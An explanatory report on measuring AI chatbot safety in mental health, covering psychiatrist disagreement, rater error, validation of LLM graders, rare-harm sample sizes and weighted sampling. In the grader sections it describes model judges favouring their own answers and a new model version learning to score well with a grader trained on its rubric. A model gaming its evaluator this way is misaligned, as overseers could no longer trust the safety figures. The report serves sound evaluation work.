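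The interviews are good evidence that the disagreement over boundaries was deliberate. Rater A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, whereas Rater C gave high marks only for the explicit reminder. But a better rubric might have reduced the disagreement. The published scale for boundaries combines disclaimers with referrals to professional care, and a response with a good referral and no disclaimer doesn't clearly match any of its five levels. If the researchers had asked two yes/no questions ("Does it say that it is an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional care?"), both psychiatrists would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but a developer could have seen that this was the dispute.

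The paper describes Rater C as seeing the most potential for harm, because C's average harm scores were the highest, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. But a 5 on the published rubric means no foreseeable harm, so by that rubric C, the psychiatrist with the strictest standards for empathy and disclaimers, considered the responses the least dangerous. Scores this close to the top of the scale also help explain the low ICCs. When most responses are similarly safe, there is little real variation between them, so even small differences between raters produce a low ICC.

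The study had only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show whether a difference in scores came from a psychiatrist's philosophy or from something else about that person. No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so the study did not measure how consistent each one was, and some disagreement that looks like a matter of principle could be ordinary inconsistency. The messages were synthetic, each conversation ended after a single response, and all three psychiatrists had trained in the United States. The researchers present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for other panels to repeat the work.

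Small panels are normal in this field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of human ratings of language models' health answers and found that panels generally had five members or fewer. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. That makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But the article does not explain how many responses the audience saw or how the researchers chose them, and a few examples picked to provoke debate would divide almost any audience.

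Psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it ran field trials in which different clinicians separately diagnosed the same people. Jafari and colleagues cite kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 for these trials, though a few diagnoses scored lower. In *DSM-5*, a collection of views on the manual, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller reports that the highest kappa was for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and that post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67. Major depression reached only 0.28, which critics held against the trials, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

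Kappa and the ICC are usually close for yes/no judgements, so they can be roughly compared. Agreement on the chatbot ratings is at the lower end of the field trials' range, around the figure for depression. Doctors who rated records from a group of Kenyan clinics agreed about as much, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Low agreement about chatbot responses may therefore be roughly what to expect when experts judge something this open to interpretation, and it doesn't show that the psychiatrists were careless. A developer should plan for this level of disagreement.

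### How rater error changes the measured improvement

Suppose that an old version gives unsafe answers 30% of the time and a new one 15%, a true reduction of 50%. The doctors who rate the answers don't know which version wrote them. They recognise 80% of the unsafe answers (their *sensitivity*) and correctly pass 85% of the safe ones (their *specificity*), so they wrongly mark 15% of safe answers as unsafe. The rates they report are:

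- Old version: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 34.5%
- New version: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 24.8%

The reduction now appears to be 28%. The doctors miss some unsafe answers from both versions, but most of the error comes from false alarms, which add a similar number of "unsafe" verdicts to each version. The error grows as failures get rarer. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, the same doctors would report 16.3% and 15.7%, so a halving of the true rate would look like a 4% reduction.

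If doctors this accurate made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 73% of the answers in the first example, with a kappa of 0.35. That agreement rate is within the range OpenAI reported. If OpenAI's clinicians made similar random errors, their figures of 39 to 52% could understate the real improvement.

Errors that depend on the version can have the opposite effect. Suppose that both versions are unsafe 20% of the time, and the doctors can tell which answers come from the new one. They rate the old version as before and report 28% unsafe answers. They are more forgiving with the new version. They recognise only 70% of its unsafe answers and pass 90% of its safe ones, so they report 22%. The company can announce a 21% reduction although nothing has improved. Without knowing whether OpenAI's clinicians were blinded, readers cannot tell whether rater error made its figures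 too low or too high.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. For example, if every doctor assumes that an answer with a helpline number must be safe, they will all rate such answers as safe, including any that are unsafe.

A company that knows its raters' sensitivity and specificity can undo the effect of random error. In the first example, it would subtract the 15% false-alarm rate from the observed 34.5% and divide by 0.65, which is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one, to get the true rate of 30%. But to measure sensitivity and specificity, the company needs answers whose correct verdicts it already knows. If psychiatrists disagree about what a good response is, someone first has to decide whose verdict counts as correct.

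### How to handle disagreement

One way to handle disagreement is to have the raters reach a consensus. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of safety in AI tutoring, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements in the first two stages, and a senior researcher settled any they could not resolve.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussing the ratings would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already discussed the rubric and understood it. They argue that after further discussion the ratings might have reflected willingness to conform instead of independent judgement. They also object that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find. This objection is stronger for questions of value, such as whether every response needs a disclaimer, than for responses that contain a wrong dose or ignore a stated plan for suicide. A company also has to decide whether to release its product,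 which requires some way of combining the ratings.

A benchmark can include consensus verdicts and still keep the original ratings. In *AURA-Eval*, three people labelled each item independently, and reviewers settled the cases that remained unresolved. The researchers stored the final verdicts separately and left the individual labels unchanged.

A majority vote needs no discussion and gives the senior person no extra influence. *SafeTutors* used one in its third stage, where all three workers chose different labels in only 4.2% of cases. Voting works well against random mistakes. The next table uses the same doctors as before, with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and the same true rates of 30% and 15%. It assumes that three doctors rate every answer and make errors independently.

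| When an answer counts as unsafe | Old version | New version | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor rates it, and objects | 34.5% | 24.8% | 28% |
| At least one of three objects | 56.8% | 47.7% | 16% |
| At least two of three object | 31.1% | 18.6% | 40% |
| All three object | 15.6% | 8.0% | 49% |

With three doctors, the same ratings support a claim of a 16%, 40% or 49% reduction, depending on how many must object for an answer to count as unsafe, so the company has to set that rule beforehand. Requiring all three to object gives almost the correct reduction but misses about half of the unsafe answers, so the absolute rates of unsafe answers come out much too low. Requiring only one objection catches 99% of the unsafe answers but produces so many false alarms that they obscure the improvement.

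Voting fails when the raters' errors have a common cause. If two of three psychiatrists share Rater A's philosophy, the majority verdict will usually be Rater A's, and the result will not show the third psychiatrist's objections. Jafari told Stanford HAI that even 1,000 experts would not solve the problem, because averaging the scores of people who disagree does not produce the truth. More raters would still make the average more reliable. If further psychiatrists resembled the first three, about nine would raise the reliability of the average across all factors to 0.75, which Cicchetti calls excellent, although reaching that level for boundaries would take about 32. Their average would be a stable estimate of how psychiatrists in general score a response. Jafari's point still holds, because a stable estimate of the profession's average view does not show that this view is the right standard.

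Better rubrics are meant to prevent disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) tested long written definitions of harmful intent on 392 conversations. For harassment, three people were not unanimous in about 4.3% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for three language models. For non-violent crime, the figures were 30.1% and 8.4%. People still disagreed often about some topics. The paper suggests that more training would help, although the definitions change too often to retrain everyone each time.

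The models' greater consistency is only partly reassuring, since models can share mistakes and do not always agree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. As a rubric becomes more detailed, its author also makes more of the judgements that a company hired experts to make.

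Raters also agree more often when they have fewer categories. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified how far a model had changed its answer after a user disagreed. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged four outcomes into two, essentially whether the model had kept its claim or dropped it. The merged categories no longer distinguished a model that stood firm from one that gave some ground. In a safety test, merging categories could give a clumsy answer and a dangerous one the same label.

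The last option is to keep the disagreement and report it. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, publishing ratings by approach, and sending the most disputed cases for closer human review. Some evidence suggests that disagreement carries useful information. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, with an average kappa of 0.33. On yes/no judgements, a language model matched the most common human label in 93% of cases when all five people agreed, but in only about 76% when no more than two did.

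Reporting each rater's results separately is especially useful for a claim of improvement, because raters can disagree about individual answers and still agree about which version is better. If a strict doctor finds that unsafe answers fell from 60% to 30% and a lenient one finds that they fell from 20% to 10%, both have found a 50% reduction. They agree about the relative improvement but not about how often either version gives unsafe answers. If a third doctor finds an increase, readers should know about it, but an average would hide it.

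But separate results give a company more figures to choose from, so it still needs one combined verdict as its main result. The study by Jafari and colleagues doesn't settle how much the choice of rater would matter in mental health. It reported how much the three psychiatrists disagreed about each model's responses, but not whether they would have ranked the four models differently. Jafari and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so other researchers can check.

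## Automated graders checked against human judgement

Expert ratings are slow and expensive. A developer that compares ten models on 1,000 conversations needs 10,000 expert verdicts, or 20,000 if two experts rate each response. A language model can do the same grading far more cheaply. Bentley, Belli and colleagues write in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that automated graders have become the norm in AI safety evaluation, but that most evaluations that use them lack a rigorous check against human judgement.

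### How human ratings validate a grader

To validate a grader, a developer has at least two experts independently rate a sample of answers, then has the grader rate the same sample using the same rubric. The developer compares how often the grader agrees with an expert with how often two experts agree with each other. Perfect agreement is impossible if the experts disagree on any answer, because the grader's rating can't match both of theirs.

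If each doctor gives the right verdict 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, two doctors would agree on 68% of answers, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A perfect grader would agree with each doctor only 80% of the time. A grader that agreed with them more than 68% of the time would have to be more accurate than the doctors. This reasoning fails if the grader and the doctors make the same mistakes.

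As with human raters, high agreement means little when almost every answer gets the same label. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared five older open models with medically trained annotators on 1,080 answers to health questions. On average, the models matched the human label for bias 97% of the time, but only 70% for the extent of possible harm and 49% for empathy. Nearly all the answers had the same bias label, so the 97% doesn't show whether a grader would catch a biased answer. Two of the five models had identical accuracy in all eight categories, perhaps because both nearly always chose the most common label. In a separate test, though, the models caught all but one of 35 deliberately false answers. Developers can show how well a grader catches bad answers by reporting its sensitivity.

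### VERA-MH and suicide risk

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Spring Health, a mental health company, built it and paid for the validation study. The company also employed all the study's authors, who hold equity in the business, and the clinicians who rated the conversations.

The researchers used language models to play 10 invented users in 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was used. They judged whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the proper limits of an AI. For each criterion, they chose "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Four language models then applied the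 same rubric.

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82) |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' majority verdict | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the majority verdict | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.87) |
| GPT-5.2 with the majority verdict | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.85) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the majority verdict | 0.77 (0.70 to 0.84) |
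| GPT-4o and the individual clinicians, as one panel | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) |

A majority verdict contains fewer individual mistakes than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. The 0.81 therefore does not mean that GPT-4o was a better rater than a clinician. The last row is a fairer comparison. Adding GPT-4o to the panel hardly changed the agreement, which suggests that it applied the rubric about as consistently as another clinician would have.

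Spring Health's clinicians agreed with one another far more than the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, where alpha never exceeded 0.21. The Spring Health clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also shared an employer, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated their agreement. The Spring Health study shows that a model can apply the company's rubric much as its own clinicians do, but outside clinicians have not yet repeated the exercise.

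The alphas also don't show how often the graders missed serious failures, which matters for safety. The clinicians' majority found "high potential for harm" in 106 ratings, and the four graders each caught between 82 and 90 of them, missing 15 to 23%. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians as often as it was more lenient, with 25 ratings each way. But it was more often too harsh about guiding users to human help (10 ratings against 4) and more often too lenient about the limits of an AI (12 against 9). Its errors may therefore not cancel out when it grades an update that changes only one kind of behaviour.

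### The Kenyan clinic visits, graded again

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that warned clinicians at Kenyan clinics about possible errors. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 patient records from clinicians with and without the tool. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then graded records under the same instructions and could cover all the visits, not just a sample.

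The first table shows agreement, measured by kappa, on whether a record contained an error. The second shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had the tool.

| Pair of raters | History-taking | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4.1 and a physician | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.346 |
| o3 and a physician | 0.306 | 0.294 | 0.307 | 0.338 |

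| Reduction in errors found by | History-taking | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 31.8% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 9.9% | 19.4% | 21.5% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 19.1% |

The models agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other, except for GPT-4.1 on investigations. But the models' ratings showed much larger improvements in history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. For the improvement in treatment, GPT-4.1's 95% interval was 19.4% to 23.7%, above the physicians' interval of 6.8% to 18.3%.

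The models may have been closer to the truth. Physicians who agreed this little probably made many random rating errors, which make a real improvement look smaller. But the tool ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and OpenAI funded the study. If GPT-4o's warnings led clinicians to write the kind of record that GPT-4.1 and o3 rate highly, the models' ratings would show an improvement that physicians' ratings would not. The agreement figures cannot distinguish these explanations because they combine records from both groups of clinicians, and the models' errors would have to be measured separately in each group.

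A grader can agree well with experts and still show an improvement that didn't happen. For example, if two versions of a chat assistant each give 200 unsafe answers in 1,000, but the new version's are harder for the grader to recognise, the grader would count fewer unsafe answers from the new version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers that the grader catches | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
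| Safe answers that it wrongly flags | 40 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Total that it reports as unsafe | 220 | 156 |

This grader grades 93% of the answers correctly and has a kappa of 0.78, but its grades show a 29% reduction. Average agreement reflects how many mistakes a grader makes, while the accuracy of a comparison depends on whether those mistakes affect both versions equally.

### How a small human-rated sample corrects a large automated one

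A developer can correct such a bias by having experts rate a random sample of answers from each version. In *prediction-powered inference*, the developer measures the difference between the grader's rate and the experts' rate on that sample, then adjusts the grader's result on the full test by that amount.

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers from each version, and doctors and the grader both mark a further 500 from each.

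| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the grader, 10,000 answers | 20% | 12% |
| Unsafe according to the grader, 500 answers | 100 (20%) | 60 (12%) |
| Unsafe according to doctors, same 500 answers | 110 (22%) | 85 (17%) |
| Correction | +2 points | +5 points |
| Corrected rate | 22% | 17% |

Correcting the grader with the doctors' 500 ratings lowers the estimated reduction from 40% to 23%. The doctors' ratings alone would also give 23%, but with a 95% interval from about 0% to 40%. If the grader and doctors disagree on about a tenth of the answers, combining them narrows the interval to 5% to 37%. The uncorrected grader has a much narrower interval, 36% to 44%, but it is centred on the wrong estimate.

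*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different correction, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, like the correction for doctors' errors described earlier. It still works when the human-rated sample contains a larger share of unsafe answers than the full test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ in this way. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human ratings estimate a single rate to within a range of 10 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a small improvement.

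The developer has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each version. Suppose the grader in the example above caught 80 of the old version's 110 unsafe answers, but only 50 of the new version's 85. Correcting each version with its own error rates again gives 23%. Pooling the two samples and using one set of error rates for both versions gives 49%, which is worse than making no correction.

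Both methods treat the human verdicts as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if the humans make mistakes, the grader's estimated error rates describe its agreement with them rather than its accuracy. A further correction is possible if the humans' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the grader's. In the Kenyan study, correcting the models with the physicians' ratings would bring the estimates for treatment back towards 12.7%, but would not show whether the physicians were right.

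### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader's errors are especially likely to favour one side when it marks its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, by margins ranging from 0.32 to 2.94 places, with GPT-5.6 Sol showing the largest.

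Hiding the names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly. The bias was about as large without the rubric, and when the researchers measured how models ranked answers from their own developer's two models. The models may prefer a familiar style or share ideas about what makes a good answer. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot yet show which rankings are closest to expert opinion.

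The effect on scores was less uniform. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers 0.32 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, although it still ranked them higher than the others did. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its grader, but with yes/no criteria instead of the rankings and scores in this study, so the size of any bias there is unknown.

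Models can still favour their own answers when they grade against precise criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on code, which can be run to check whether it works. GPT-5 made few mistakes, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from other developers' models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100, measured against the majority verdict of five other models. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe bad behaviour and on those about emergency referrals, both of which are common in safety tests.

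Some apparent self-preference may just be poor grading. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also approve another model's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) adjusted for this and found that only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant. Those examples still accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, so the adjustment weakens many individual findings more than it weakens the overall evidence for self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a recent, highly capable model can still have a strong bias.

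When a developer compares two of its own models, a grader's preference for that developer's models may partly cancel out. The greater danger is that the new version has learned to score well with the grader because the developer trained it on the grader's rubric or verdicts, as OpenAI did with the guides behind its October 2025 update.

Using graders from several developers helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining several graders for VERA-MH. But graders on a panel can still make the same mistakes, so a panel does not replace human ratings of each version.

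Replacing a model grader with fixed rules does not necessarily remove the conflict of interest. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests whether models recognise patients who need more than routine care, and scores the answers by fixed rules. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft those rules, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the reference verdicts used to validate them. The three models came first, second and fourth out of 20. The company marks their results as provisional until clinicians or an independent adjudicator have checked the reference verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such role, came fifth with 68.5 points to Opus 5.5's 73.5, a gap that could be due to chance.

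## Rare harms and the number of cases a claim needs

Claims about rare harms need tests on hundreds of thousands of answers, which automated graders make affordable. If a chat assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers, a test on 1,000 answers will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but it would also find nothing nine times out of ten if the true rate were ten times as high. Rates this low still matter because, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), people query language models billions of times a day. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion answers would include 10,000 dangerous ones.

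### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose raters check *n* cases and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To claim fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 cases, a company needs about 300,000 cases with none. One company that advertised such a rate later reached a legal settlement over its claims.

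The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with a complication rate of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

A clean result also depends on how carefully people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If raters recognise only 80% of severe errors, the company needs 375,000 clean cases instead of 300,000 to support the same claim.

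One severe error raises the requirement sharply.

| Severe errors found | Cases needed to claim fewer than 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

The company has to choose the number of cases before testing starts. If it finds an error and keeps adding cases until the bound drops below its target, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also plan for more than the minimum of 300,000 cases, because a product with a true rate of 0.5 per 100,000, half the advertised limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through that many without an error.

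Looking for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a sample that large could rule out a rate above 1 in 233,000. But they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least 10 times, and they wanted 95% confidence for up to 10 new behaviours at once. Together, these conditions raised the limit to 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore recommends other methods for the rarest risks, such as deliberately trying to provoke failures.

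### How many cases it takes to detect an improvement

A claim that a new version has halved a rare harm needs enough failures from the old version to make the difference visible. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that a real improvement of the stated size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. With a failure rate of *p* in the old version and *q* in the new one, each version needs about

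7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

cases. The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance.

| Failure rate, old to new | Cases per version, perfect raters | Cases per version, raters wrongly flag 1 safe case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 5,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 | 4.7 million | 630 million |

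With perfect raters, a test needs roughly 40 to 50 failures from the old version and half as many from the new one, almost regardless of how rare the harm is. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many cases. This is why a randomised trial of the Kenyan clinics' warning tool was too small to measure rare harms.

The last column assumes that raters catch every real failure. False alarms make an improvement look smaller, and so harder to detect, as in the earlier example of doctors' ratings. If raters wrongly flag even 1 in 1,000 safe cases, they would report a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% as a fall from about 0.2% to 0.15%, and detecting it would take more than twice as many cases. If the real failure rate were 1 per 100,000, the same raters would report about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

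False alarms make it almost impossible for a large test to produce no flags. Raters who wrongly flag one safe answer in 1,000 would flag about 300 in a sample of 300,000. The company can easily have more experienced reviewers check those 300, but this second check won't find harmful answers that the first raters missed.

### How the unit and the definition change the rate

A rate of 1 per 100,000 could refer to sentences, documents or patients. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them mock consultations. The study had 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, each covering 25 consultations.

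Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Errors | Number | Share of sentences | Per 100 notes |
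|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 19 |
| All omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 380 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 64 |

The two headline rates, 1.47% and 3.45%, have different denominators. A transcript contains many sentences that no note needs, which makes the omission rate look low. Major errors of either kind affect well under 1% of sentences. There were still 370 of them in 450 notes, or about four for every five notes, though some notes contained several.

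The average note had 29 sentences. If a product made 1 severe error per 100,000 sentences, it would make about 29 per 100,000 notes, and a patient with ten notes a year would have roughly a 1 in 350 chance of at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these rates, but the per-sentence rate would sound safest.

"Major" is also ambiguous. The same paper grades the possible consequences of errors on a scale adapted from medical device safety, where a "major" consequence for a single patient means death or a severe injury without quick recovery. A developer who counted only errors that could have such consequences would report a much lower rate from the same notes.

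The totals combine all 18 experiments, so they do not describe any one product. One failed method, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

The best results come from much smaller samples. Over several rounds of changes to one kind of prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 in 25 notes. With so few notes, up to 11% of future notes could still have a major omission. Asgari and colleagues also compared prompts on the same consultations, so the final prompt may suit those consultations better than new ones. In another comparison, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good and errors were independent, five errors would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time.

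The paper reports that major errors fell below published rates for human note-takers. The human figure, 1 error and 4 omissions per note, came from an earlier study that had not assessed how errors affected patient safety. The notes with no major omissions still had 54 minor ones, or about 2 per note. This is better than the human figure, but by less than a comparison of major errors alone suggests. When the team's own clinicians wrote notes, they hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts.

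### Finding rare conversations

A developer has to find conversations with people in crisis before it can measure how its chatbot responds to them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate is seven times higher by user than by message, so the choice of unit matters here too.

Suppose a detector recognises 99% of the messages with such signs and correctly passes 99.9% of the others. In a million messages, it would produce these results:

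| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 100 | 99 |
| No such signs | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 flagged messages, or 9%, are real cases. Few detectors are this accurate, but real cases are so rare that even a tiny error rate on ordinary messages produces more false flags than true ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more people in danger.

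A company that counted every flag as a real case would report signs of psychosis or mania in 0.11% of messages, eleven times the true share. Counting every user with a flagged message would inflate the figure even more, because someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent. Far more than 0.07% of users would therefore appear to be in crisis.

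An increase in false alarms can also create an apparent safety improvement. Suppose the chatbot responds badly to 20% of the real cases and well to everyone else. Among the 1,099 flagged messages, it gives about 20 bad responses, a rate of 1.8%. If the detector later raises 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, the same 20 bad responses give a rate of only 0.9%. The company could announce a reduction of nearly half although the chatbot had not changed. To compare production traffic before and after an update, a developer should run the same detector on both periods and have people check how many of the flags are correct in each.

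Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is correct. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Even if a study of 13,000 people finds no false alarms, by the rule of three the rate could still be 3 in 13,000, and then fewer than 2% of positive results would be correct.

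### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a random sample of production traffic is often not enough to establish that the rate of a rare harm is above zero. A company can instead check risky conversations more often and then correct the estimated rate for this oversampling.

Suppose an automated risk score flags 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. Raters check 5,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each flagged conversation they check represents 2 conversations, and each unflagged one they check represents 198.

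| | Risky group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Checked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe errors found | 50 | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | 198 |
| Estimated severe errors | 100 | 198 |

The estimate is 298 severe errors per million conversations, or about 0.03%. Without the weights, 51 errors in 10,000 checked conversations would give a rate of 0.51%, about 17 times the weighted estimate. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have contained about 3 errors, too few to learn much about what goes wrong.

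The correction works only if every conversation has a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. If the company had checked only the risky group, it would have missed about two thirds of the estimated errors, and weighting could not have corrected for them. Test cases picked because they looked difficult have no known chance of selection, so weighting cannot turn their results into a rate for everyday use. This is a problem for the hard conversations that OpenAI's clinicians rated, because OpenAI gave no selection probabilities for them.

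*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate what share of the content that users view breaks the platform's rules. The system uses risk scores to choose which items a language model checks, but does not count the scores as evidence of a violation. For three kinds of content, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by number of views alone.

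In a simulation with made-up data, Dobi and colleagues found that a poor risk score made the estimate less precise but did not bias it. When they favoured risky items too strongly, the sample contained many more violations, but the uncertainty range was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting, because a few rarely sampled items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

Large weights also magnify raters' mistakes. If raters in the example above wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 1,000, they would flag about 5 harmless conversations outside the risky group. At a weight of 198 each, those 5 would add 990 nonexistent errors to an estimate of 298. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their automated grader mainly to avoid false alarms, and have people check a sample drawn with the same probabilities as the main one.

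Even with weighting, a small sample of low-risk cases can miss a lot of harm. If raters had found no errors among the 5,000 conversations outside the risky group, the estimate would have fallen to 100 per million. But by the rule of three, the low-risk group could still have contained nearly 600 errors. Meta, which uses similar sampling for some violations on Facebook and Instagram, publishes only an upper limit when it finds too few violations to estimate a rate.

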